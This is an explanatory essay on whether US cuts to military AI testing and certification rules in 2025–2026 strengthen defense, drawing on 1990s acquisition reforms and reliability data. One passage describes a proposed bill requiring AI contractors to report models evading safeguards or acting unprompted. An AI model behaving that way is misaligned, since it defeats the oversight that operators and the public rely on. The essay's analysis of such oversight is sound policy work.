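# Does Cutting AI Safety Rules Make National Defense Stronger?

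## What counts as a safety rule, and how to judge whether cutting one helps

Armed forces test equipment before they rely on it, and in the United States many rules govern that testing. Congress wrote some, the defense department wrote others for itself, and a few are in contracts with suppliers. Most were developed for ships, aircraft and missiles that take many years to build, whereas companies release new AI models every few months and the department wants the latest ones in service within weeks. Since 2025 the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, has removed or waived many of the rules that affect AI, arguing that they slow it down while its rivals press ahead. Critics answer that testing and certification prevent failures that would do far more harm than a few months of delay.

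Both sides make claims about cause and effect that past cases can support or undermine. But people use "safety rules" to mean quite different things, so a case that bears on one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

### Five kinds of rule

Civil AI laws apply to the companies that build AI models, whoever their customers are. A 2025 California law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. These laws place few direct limits on armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of them, exempts systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. So the argument that repealing a civil AI law would strengthen defense depends on companies building better models, or building them sooner, and the military then buying them.

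The defense department's own AI policies are orders from its leaders to its staff. The best known is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires rigorous testing of weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. Outside some defensive and non-lethal uses, these weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they are issued to units. The department can rewrite the directive itself, and a White House memorandum in mid-2026 gave it 90 days to review and update the text, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Such a policy need not slow weapons development, though. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it would help people who develop robotic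 weapons, because it added a flowchart of the approval steps and a working group to serve as a clearinghouse, without major new limits.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapons program from going beyond "low-rate initial production", the small first batch, until it has completed operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must then report to Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The rule limits mass production but allows early use. If the department sends a weapon into operations first, the Director must send Congress the report as soon as practicable. A companion section covers live-fire tests, in which testers shoot real munitions at a vehicle or fire a missile at a real target. The Secretary can waive those tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the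 President can suspend the whole section in time of war or mobilization.

Whether the department can cut a rule on its own therefore depends on whether Congress wrote it. In May 2025 the Secretary told DOT&E to drop its non-statutory functions, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A duty can also weaken while it remains in law if its funding is cut. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress can also turn a department rule into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would do this for the review process of Directive 3000.09, taking it out of the department's sole control.

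Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets a set standard and may be used. Aircraft software has its own standard, DO-178C, which came from civil aviation. Software on government networks needs a security approval called an authority to operate. The Department of Defense's testing instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), leaves it to each program manager to work out which certifications a system needs, and when.

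Vendors' use limits differ from the other safety rules because no government imposes them. An AI company may license its model on condition that the customer not use it for certain jobs. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fell out over issues including the model's use in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. A month earlier, the Department of War (2026) had ordered its buyers to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. A use limit may keep a model away from work it does badly, but it involves no testing, so removing it saves no testing time and doesn't show whether the model is fit for the newly permitted job.

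### Testing, certification and assurance

Suppose an army buys a drone that flies water, batteries and ammunition to platoons and uses an AI vision model to choose where to land. It carries no weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. Suppose also that the program is large enough to fall under the testing statute.

Developmental testing is meant to find and fix faults while the manufacturer and the program office are still building the drone. Engineers load the drone with 50 kilograms, fly it in measured winds, and shut off a motor to see what happens. Soldiers also take part. In guidance on its testing rules, the Department of Defense (2023) asks for real operators to run whole missions in a controlled setting, to expose confusing screens and controls before the harder tests begin.

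In operational testing, the people who will use the finished drone try it in the field. The U.S. Code defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of equipment meant for "typical military users". So a supply company flies the drone at night and in rain while another unit jams its radio link. The manufacturer's staff can take part only in roles they would also fill in combat, and a computer simulation on its own does not count. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can report directly to the Secretary of Defense without clearing it with the officials who buy weapons. The office does not have to evaluate its own work, because the director has no responsibility for developmental testing.

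Verification checks the drone against its written requirements, and validation checks it against what the platoon needs. A drone can easily pass the first and fail the second. Suppose the requirement is to carry 50 kilograms over 20 kilometers, and the drone does this on a mild day. It passes verification. But if the platoon is on a cold ridge where batteries lose much of their charge, the drone fails validation because the requirement didn't account for the cold. Only a test in conditions like those on the ridge would expose the mistake.

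Certifying the drone would require at least two decisions. An airworthiness authority decides whether it may fly, and a security official decides whether its control software may run on the army's network. The evidence about the drone comes from the tests, not from these decisions, but people often run the tests because they need to satisfy an authority.

Operational suitability is whether a unit can keep a system working in the field. A drone may deliver every load perfectly and still spend half its days grounded, waiting for a rotor bearing. The Department of Defense includes reliability, maintainability, availability, training and manpower in this category.

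All of this contributes to assurance, which means evidence-based justification for believing that a system will do what it should, safely, in its intended use. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's own AI office, define it in much the same way in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They add that the justification has to last for the system's whole life, which is difficult with AI. Engineers can chart how a rotor bearing wears out, but the vision model may mistake a snow-covered roof for a landing pad because it met no such roof in training, and testers cannot try every scene. Its performance can also shift after an update or a change of season. They therefore treat re-testing after fielding as part of assurance.

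### Two chains of cause and effect

The argument for cutting rules is that programs would spend less time waiting for tests and approvals, so new systems would reach units sooner. Those units would also learn sooner what works, and the manufacturer could send out a better version. Newer equipment and more practice using it would make the force stronger. The Department of War summarized this argument as "speed wins" in its January 2026 AI strategy.

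The argument against cutting safety rules is that it leaves a force weaker than if it had waited. Less testing produces less evidence of how a system performs, so more faults reach the field. Some faults kill people on the force's own side, and others leave equipment idle. Soldiers who have seen a system fail stop using it, and allies hesitate to fight beside it.

Neither chain is absurd, and both can be true of different systems. Evidence can get a grip on them at four places.

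One question is whether the rule caused the delay at all. Programs do report that problems they discovered in testing held them up, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found. But those problems existed before the tests found them. If a program skips the test that would have found a cracked rotor, the drone stays on schedule and the platoon receives it with the crack. GAO recommended bringing testers in earlier and testing repeatedly, which it expects to speed programs up. Program managers have a reason to resent the tests either way, since the law makes each program pay for its own. Kapusta and colleagues go further than GAO and blame slow adoption of AI partly on uncertainty about what testing and evidence the department wants. If they are right, a clear rule is faster than no rule. Their paper is a proposal, however, and settling the point would require comparing real programs.

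Another is whether the time saved produced working equipment, as opposed to deliveries. Availability figures answer that, where somebody kept them.

Showing that a skipped safety check led to a failure is harder. An accident after a waiver proves little by itself, because tested systems have accidents too. The case also depends on whether the check would have caught the fault and whether anyone would have acted on the finding.

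The last factor is trust, which shows in whether operators switch the system on and whether allies agree to work with it. Trust beyond what the evidence supports is a hazard, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias.

"Stronger" also has several possible meanings. It could mean capability in service, which is the number of working systems that units have on a given day; losses avoided, including those a force inflicts on itself; the trust of operators and allies, without which equipment goes unused; or deterrence, which depends on what an enemy believes. Deterrence is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the attacks it prevented. A force can be strong by one of these measures and weak by another. For example, a thousand drones in a parade may deter an enemy who doesn't know that half of them are broken,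 at least until the first battle.

### What six months are worth

In a hypothetical example, the army can field a cargo drone now, with faults that leave it available half the time. Or it can spend six more months on testing and repair and field a drone that is available 80% of the time. The two options can be compared by "usable months," the number of months in service multiplied by the share of time the drone is available.

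| Months from now | Field now, 50% available | Field six months later, 80% available |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 36 | 18 | 24 |

The early drone provides more service over one year, but the later one provides a third more over three years. After T months, the early drone has provided 0.5 × T months of service and the later one 0.8 × (T − 6), so they are level at 16 months. In general, the break-even point is b × d ÷ (b − a), where a is the early drone's availability, b is the later drone's availability and d is the delay in months. If testing took a year instead of six months, the break-even point would be 32 months. If six months of testing raised availability only to 60%, it would be 36 months. The case for going early is therefore stronger when testing is slow or fixes little.

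The result therefore depends heavily on how long the army expects to need the drone before something replaces it or the war ends. In the January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told its staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In this calculation, that means assuming a short time horizon. That assumption may be right, but someone planning for a war five years off would get the opposite result from the same figures.

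The sum leaves out friendly losses. A month in which the drone drops a crate of ammunition on its own platoon still counts as usable, and soldiers' deaths can't be converted into months of availability.

It also assumes the enemy doesn't adapt. Suppose the enemy needs a year of facing the drone in combat to learn how to defeat it. The early drone then gives 6 usable months, while the later one, which serves from month 6 to month 18, gives 9.6. But if the enemy will have a counter ready in month 12 whatever the army does, the early drone still gives 6 usable months and the later one only 4.8. The better choice therefore depends on whether the enemy learns from fighting the drone or in some other way, and an army may not find out which until afterwards.

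Repair in the field strengthens the case for fielding the drone early. If units and the manufacturer can bring the early drone up to 80% while it is in service, and finish before month 16, it stays ahead permanently. If they finish by month 10, its lead is 1.8 usable months. But redesign is cheaper and easier when problems surface early in development, which is why the Department of Defense wants realistic conditions in the test program from the start. Replacing a vision model takes only a software update if the drone's computer can run the new one, but a rotor that cracks in the cold means recalling every drone from the platoons that have come to depend on it.

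## The US directives of 2025 and 2026 and the arguments over them

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the President and the Secretary of War remade American policy on military AI through a series of orders and memoranda, none of which needed a vote in Congress. They cut some rules, as critics complain, but kept others and added new ones, sometimes in the same document.

### From the Biden order to the AI Action Plan

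On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI. That order had required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI. He also told officials to review agencies' actions under the old order and gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

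This changed less for the armed forces than it seemed to, because Biden had covered military and intelligence uses of AI in a separate document, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024. A companion framework banned some uses and required testing and risk assessment for others. NSM-25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Trump took office.

The action plan, published in July 2025, is a set of recommendations and is not binding by itself. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a later directive lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy. The plan urged the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively, but it also recommended a virtual proving ground for military AI, research into more robust and controllable AI systems, and better evaluation methods. In the same month, Trump barred federal agencies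 from using models with "ideological biases", which added a condition for vendors.

### The January 2026 strategy

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the department's AI strategy on January 9, 2026. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), it was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years and, like the 2023 version, called for rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. The 2026 strategy was far more specific about how to adopt them.

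Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. It cannot waive the operational testing law, but that law covers major weapons programs, which probably don't include chatbot subscriptions. The board may therefore be able to waive most of the testing rules that apply to much commercial AI.

It is hard to tell from Hegseth's wording how far he meant to cut testing itself. The Department of War listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". That could mean that staff should remove whatever delays tests, or that the tests are themselves blockers. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which gives some support to the second reading. Hegseth's speech launching the strategy was no clearer. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI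 Development*, reported him as saying that barriers to testing were now "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

One of the cuts seems to carry little risk. Hegseth asked for faster "reciprocity" on authorities to operate, which means that if the Navy has already approved a piece of software, the Army accepts that approval instead of repeating the work. This saves time and loses little evidence, as long as the Army uses the software in much the same way.

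The deadline for new models is more demanding. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing vendors. He also ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but no count of errors or failures. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. The only new benchmark he ordered for the models themselves was for "objectivity", meaning the absence of ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers.

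Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate the size of either risk, so a program manager cannot tell from this sentence when a model is too poorly aligned to use.

The order to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts gave buyers 180 days, until early July 2026. Defense One warned that these terms leave AI subject only to the ordinary law on the use of force, while an older preference for "meaningful human control" remains in place, so commanders may interpret the two differently. The concern is reasonable, though the Pentagon's weapons directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a weaker standard than "meaningful human control".

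### NSPM-11

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, which the White House describes as strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on June 5 and affects the military more directly. It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and set policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

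Adoption means removing "unnecessary barriers" and getting frontier models to staff "without delay". Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source AI to military needs, using several suppliers. Accountability means keeping commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and forbidding unlawful surveillance and censorship.

The assurance heading is the surprise in a document meant to speed things up. It requires that all the AI these agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that they test, evaluate, validate and verify it. The definitions are fairly exact:

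- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

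Robustness in this sense is a demanding standard. The cargo drone in the earlier example would be reliable if it landed properly on the kinds of ground its makers planned for. To be robust, it would also have to handle the snow-covered roof, which it never encountered in training.

Yet the White House set no threshold for any of the four, and named no official who must confirm that a system meets them before a unit uses it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the approach is sound in principle. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he says the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Under Biden, he notes, companies voluntarily submitted frontier models to a civilian standards body for testing, whereas now the agencies will do the testing themselves and write assurance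 into contracts. But he adds that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it".

Most of those means did not exist on June 5. The White House ordered them with deadlines, which fall as follows.

| Due | What the White House ordered |
|---|---|
| 90 days (September 3, 2026) | An updated Directive 3000.09; a governance policy for AI in national security systems; a classified annex; a plan for computing resources, including an AI test range |
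| 120 days (October 3, 2026) | Faster buying procedures; a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance; standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation; shared data and model exchanges; a training curriculum |
| Every year | A review of Directive 3000.09 and of each agency's related guidance |

Trump withdrew the old guidance immediately but allowed 90 days for its replacement, so agencies had only their own internal policies for up to three months. The rules for autonomous weapons were due a month before the methods for testing AI.

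Under the assurance heading, agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Most readers took the vendor rule as an answer to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It could protect a unit from losing a tool in mid-mission, which is a form of reliability, but it does not establish whether the tool works.

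Opinions of the memorandum differ less than its politics would suggest. Small Wars Journal (2026) found that the memorandum kept its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the multi-layered reviews before deployment. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging-capabilities policy under Biden, saw "more continuity than change". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. But the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

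Rule-making also continued after June. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

### Directive 3000.09 and its missing update

The directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision did not change its core, according to the announcement reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive bans no class of weapon, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined.

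Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on what it does without a person. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* exempts homing missiles that strike only targets an operator has chosen, which it classes as semi-autonomous. It also exempts supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden barrage, and systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them by itself needs approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before it reaches units, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve it.

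The testing rules cover more weapons than the senior review does. Testers must show that a system works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The system must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for input. The directive already allows for software changes, after which engineers must check that safety features still work, with automated tests where possible. It also already allows for urgent military need, when the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal one.

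The Pentagon has described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. It told NOTUS, for the article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive's senior review process is for weapons that need no further human action once activated.

A week after Trump ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an update that weakened the reviews "risks friendly fire and civilian harm". Nobody had seen the revised text when he wrote. Horowitz thought an update made sense given how fast the technology moves,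 and that a clearer document might help the public too, but that everything depended on its content.

The deadline for a revised directive passed on September 3, but the department does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so its content is still unknown. The department has moved faster on organization. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for shaping it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

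### What Congress may add

The annual defense authorization bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law. The House and Senate have separate versions for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

The Senate committee's version would write the directive's review process into law and set engineering requirements for "human judgment". Weapons would need a way for operators to supervise and stop them, a fail-safe that returns manual control, and a record of the data and logic behind target selection. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would make the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department wants to cut sharply, responsible for checking these systems against adaptive enemies. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon,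 though not from helping to target one. Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The same committee told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so its members evidently didn't think the safeguards conflicted with speed.

A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee drafted an AI incident reporting program, a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. The full committee approved its defense authorization bill by 44 votes to 12, but the House passed it on July 22 by only 216 to 212, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee draft. The bill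 does not appear to have become law by early December. That is late, but not alarmingly so, because Congress has passed a defense authorization bill for 65 years running, on average 45 days after the fiscal year starts on October 1.

In October, Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate Senate bill that deals with the companies, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any "concerning" behavior such as evading safeguards or acting unprompted. They would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours and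 material flaws in a model within seven days, and re-certify their information at least every 90 days.

Gillibrand presents the bill as a guardrail on powerful AI, while Banks presents it as a way to keep adversaries from stealing the technology. The bill remains a proposal. If it passed, the Pentagon would learn of a model's faults from the company that built it. That would be useful, but the Pentagon would still need to test the model in the job a unit has for it.

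### The case for cutting

White House officials argue for speed by saying that competitors have been fielding AI and autonomous weapons with little regard for oversight while American bureaucracy held adoption back. NSPM-11 gives no figures for this gap. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" among the weaknesses that military operations in 2026 exposed.

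Supporters add that advantage comes more from using AI widely than from inventing it. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board, has stressed that the department has long under-deployed AI. If rival armies can get models nearly as good, the advantage goes to the army with more people who know what the models are good for, which people learn by working with them.

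The argument that software changes quickly is the hardest to answer. Suppose a vendor releases a new model every three months and approval takes nine. The newest model in service is then always between nine and twelve months old, and three releases behind. If approval takes one month, the model is between one and four months old and at most one release behind. In the cargo drone example, the early drone stayed ahead of the better-tested one for 16 months. A model that is replaced by a better one every quarter isn't in use that long, so a long test before first use has almost no time to make up for the delay.

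Compliance can also keep commercial firms away. Suppose the paperwork costs $2 million. A company with a $200 million contract could easily absorb that, but a startup hoping for a $3 million order would sell to hospitals instead. The department would lose the startup's product without ever learning what it offered. Hegseth's demand for modular systems, in which one company's component can replace another's, addresses the same problem in a different way.

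Finally, some faults show up only when people use a system. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years", and his chatbot platform is meant for three million people, a scale of use that no test range can reproduce.

This last argument is a good one if three conditions hold. First, somebody has to record the failures, which the strategy's metrics don't do. The Senate's repository and the House subcommittee's reporting program both would, so they would help the fast approach as much as they would slow it. Second, the faults must be minor and easy to notice. A chatbot that misquotes a travel regulation wastes ten minutes of a clerk's time, and the clerk may well notice. If a targeting aid misidentifies a building, people may never discover the mistake, because the strike destroys the evidence. Third, what people learn about one model has to carry over to the next. If the department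 swaps models every few months, some of what users have learned stops applying each time. Automated tests that engineers rerun on every new release would help, and Directive 3000.09 already calls for them after software changes.

### The case against

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments are giving up lasting safety for a lead over rivals that lasts only months. The performance gap between American and Chinese models, for example, shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also disputes that deregulation speeds innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He expects weaker oversight to harm security directly by putting tools for propaganda, and later for biological weapons, within reach of more people.

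A defender of the Pentagon can accept that the gap is shrinking and argue that, if every power has similar models, holding back American adoption gives up the one advantage left. Abiri's figures are evidence against relaxing the rules on companies that build AI, because a short lead doesn't justify a permanent loss of oversight. They are weak evidence against letting the military use existing models sooner. His argument for clear rules does apply to the military. Kapusta and colleagues also complain that the Pentagon's own requirements are unclear, and a board that waives them case by case, month by month, could easily add to the uncertainty.

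Heidy Khlaif and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, draw on safety engineering in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They describe how nuclear and defense engineers worked for decades to agreed risk thresholds, levels of danger that a society has decided to accept. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have replaced these thresholds with vaguer terms of their own and used the idea of an arms race to justify lower standards. Hegseth's sentence about "imperfect alignment", written nine months later, fits their description well because it weighs one unmeasured risk against another.

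The obvious reply is that nobody can yet show a failure rate for a large language model as engineers can for a reactor valve, so the old thresholds would amount to a ban. Khlaif and Myers West accept that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, should get no exemption. That seems right for a system that picks targets but excessive for one that drafts memos. Much of the disagreement arises because the same documents cover both. Hegseth's seven lead projects range from an office chatbot to AI agents that help with "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and his instructions on speed apply to all of them. A rule that sorted uses by how much harm a mistake could do might satisfy most people on each side. The companion framework to NSM-25, which Trump rescinded, was an attempt at such a rule.

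Horowitz raises a different objection, that a policy built on accountability works only if the people in charge respect checks on their power. He doubts that Congress and the public believe this administration does. He also wonders how the country gains by giving up a leading AI company's technology. This complicates the argument about deterring firms, because a vendor that might lose its contracts for repeatedly insisting on use limits also has a reason to stay away. Administration officials would answer that a military can't depend on a supplier who may switch off a tool or veto a lawful mission. Both risks are real, and nobody has published an estimate of either.

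### How far civil AI law reaches defense

Politicians often defend cuts to civil AI law on national-security grounds. Very little of that law directly affects the military, according to Deborah Cheverton's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. But Cheverton argues that civil law can affect defense indirectly despite military exemptions, because soldiers and civilians use the same technology. Civil rules can shape which products exist for armies to buy, courts can interpret civil law in ways that constrain defense, and regulation can add cost or risk for companies that develop AI for military customers.

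If a company also sells a military system for civilian purposes, or an army lends one to the police, the European Union's AI Act applies to the system in that role. Similarly, an American company that offers a general-purpose model to European businesses must meet the Act's duties for makers of such models, even if the Pentagon is also a customer. The defense ministry has no paperwork to file, but the company may pass on the cost of complying or release the model later.

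Nobody has measured the size of that effect, and it could run in the other direction. A company that has already documented its safety tests for a European regulator can give the same evidence to a military buyer at no extra cost, and the assurance heading of NSPM-11 calls for evidence of this kind. Repealing a civil law might therefore save the vendor some time but leave the army with less information. The legislative framework that Trump proposed in March 2026 concerns children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, according to the White House, and a law on those subjects would change military testing very little.

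Britain has kept its regulation of AI companies separate from its rules for military AI. In January 2025 its government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the investor Matt Clifford. The plan covers computing power, talent and adoption across the economy, and treats light regulation as a national strength. Two months earlier the Ministry of Defence had issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, known as JSP 936. It requires the ministry's staff to manage ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life and to name the people responsible for them. The ministry did not withdraw the directive when the plan came out. A government can therefore regulate AI companies lightly and still set strict rules for the AI its forces use, though Britain has not published figures showing whether JSP 936 slows its forces down.

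## The acquisition reforms of the 1990s and the failures that followed

It is too early to know how the cuts of 2025 and 2026 will affect American weapons, but the Pentagon made cuts for a similar reason in the 1990s, and there are now about thirty years of results to study. Officials then also believed that their own rules kept good commercial technology out of the armed forces, and they removed many of the rules and many of the people who enforced them.

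### What the reforms removed

After the Cold War, Congress and the White House wanted to spend less on defense. The Pentagon bought equipment using thousands of military specifications and standards, which told suppliers in detail how to design, make and test a product. In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry directed buyers to specify the performance they needed or use commercial standards, and to get a waiver before imposing a military specification. Later that year the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand and the consultancy TASC estimated that the Pentagon's rules and practices added about 18 percent to its contractors' costs.

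New contracts also gave contractors "total system performance responsibility", which meant the government described the result it wanted and left the contractor to run the program, often including most of the developmental testing. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported in *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) that some contracts of the period didn't even give the government the right to see the contractor's test data.

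Meanwhile Congress ordered cuts to the acquisition workforce in four successive defense bills, for fiscal 1996 to 1999. The Board gives these figures for the effect on testing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in Army developmental testing, 1991 and 2007 | 1,836 | 61 |
| Army civilians in the same work | 5,610 | 3,076 |
| Army contractors in the same work | 3,072 | 4,599 |
| Contractors' share of the Air Force test workforce, 1994 and 2003 | 20% | 50% |
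| Air Force developmental test reports a year, 1980s and since the mid-1990s | about 200 | about 50 |
| Reliability staff in one major buying organization | 50 | 5 |

In 1999 the Pentagon also broke up its central office for developmental testing. DOT&E survived because Congress had created it by law.

The best-known success of the reforms is JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Its managers dropped nearly all the military specifications, and the kit cost under $20,000, when officials had expected about $40,000. But they kept the testing, and crews released more than 450 of the bombs in trials before the weapon succeeded over Kosovo in 1999.

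Savings across the whole department are harder to find. When the research institute RAND reviewed the claims in 2001, most of the figures were forecasts by people inside the programs, and few programs had finished, so there was little to check them against. These forecasts also tended to cover the purchase price, which is the smaller part of lifetime cost. For a fighter aircraft, research takes 9 percent of lifetime cost, procurement 30 percent, and operation and upkeep 62 percent, according to DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010). If a reform cuts the purchase price by 10 percent, a 5 percent rise in operation and upkeep costs cancels the gain. Upkeep depends mostly on how often the aircraft breaks.

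### How reliability growth works

The reforms did the most damage to the practice of reliability growth. Suppose engineers fly the cargo drone from the earlier example for 320 hours and it fails 32 times, a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 10 hours. They find that a connector that shakes loose caused 10 of the failures and an overheating motor controller caused 8, so they add a latch and a heat sink. Over the next 320 hours, the drone fails 16 times, and its MTBF rises to 20 hours. They fix the next most common faults, and over another 320 hours it fails 8 times, raising the MTBF to 40 hours.

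Managers plot these figures against a planned curve. If the drone falls below the curve, they learn of the problem while the design is still cheap to change.

If failures occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of finishing a mission of t hours without one is e^(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. For a two-hour delivery, the drone's chance rises from 82 percent at the start to 95 percent at the end.

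The alternative is to build the drone and check its reliability in a final test. DOT&E's *FY 2012 Annual Report* works through a requirement of 99 percent reliability over a six-hour mission, which implies an MTBF of about 600 hours and takes at least 1,800 hours of testing to prove. By the same formula, if the true MTBF were only 600 hours, the chance of flying 1,800 hours without a failure would be e^(−3), or 5 percent, so a test with no failures gives 95 percent confidence that the MTBF exceeds 600 hours. A single failure means more hours of testing. If the system fails the final test, the engineers find out after the design is fixed and most of the money is spent.

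The services adopted reliability growth in the 1970s on industry's advice, and the Pentagon wrote it into a military standard in 1980. The Defense Science Board reports that programs using it between 1980 and 1988 raised their mean time between failures (MTBF) by an average factor of four. That figure has no comparison group, and programs without a formal growth plan also fix some of their faults, so the practice can't be credited with all of the improvement. Still, the Black Hawk helicopter, the Abrams tank and the Patriot missile system all used it.

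In the mid-to-late 1990s most programs stopped. By 2008 they had gone about a decade without it.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Pentagon had asked the Board's task force why so many weapons were failing their operational tests. Its fourteen members started work in the summer of 2007 and based their judgment on briefings from the services, test results and staffing records. They did not compare matched programs with and without growth testing, and enough of these would have been hard to find.

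About half of the programs that had finished initial operational testing since 2000 had not been rated both effective and suitable. Most of the problems were with suitability, and most of those were due to poor reliability. According to the interpretation of the Board's chart in the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), only a third of the largest Army programs tested between 1997 and 2006 met their reliability requirements.

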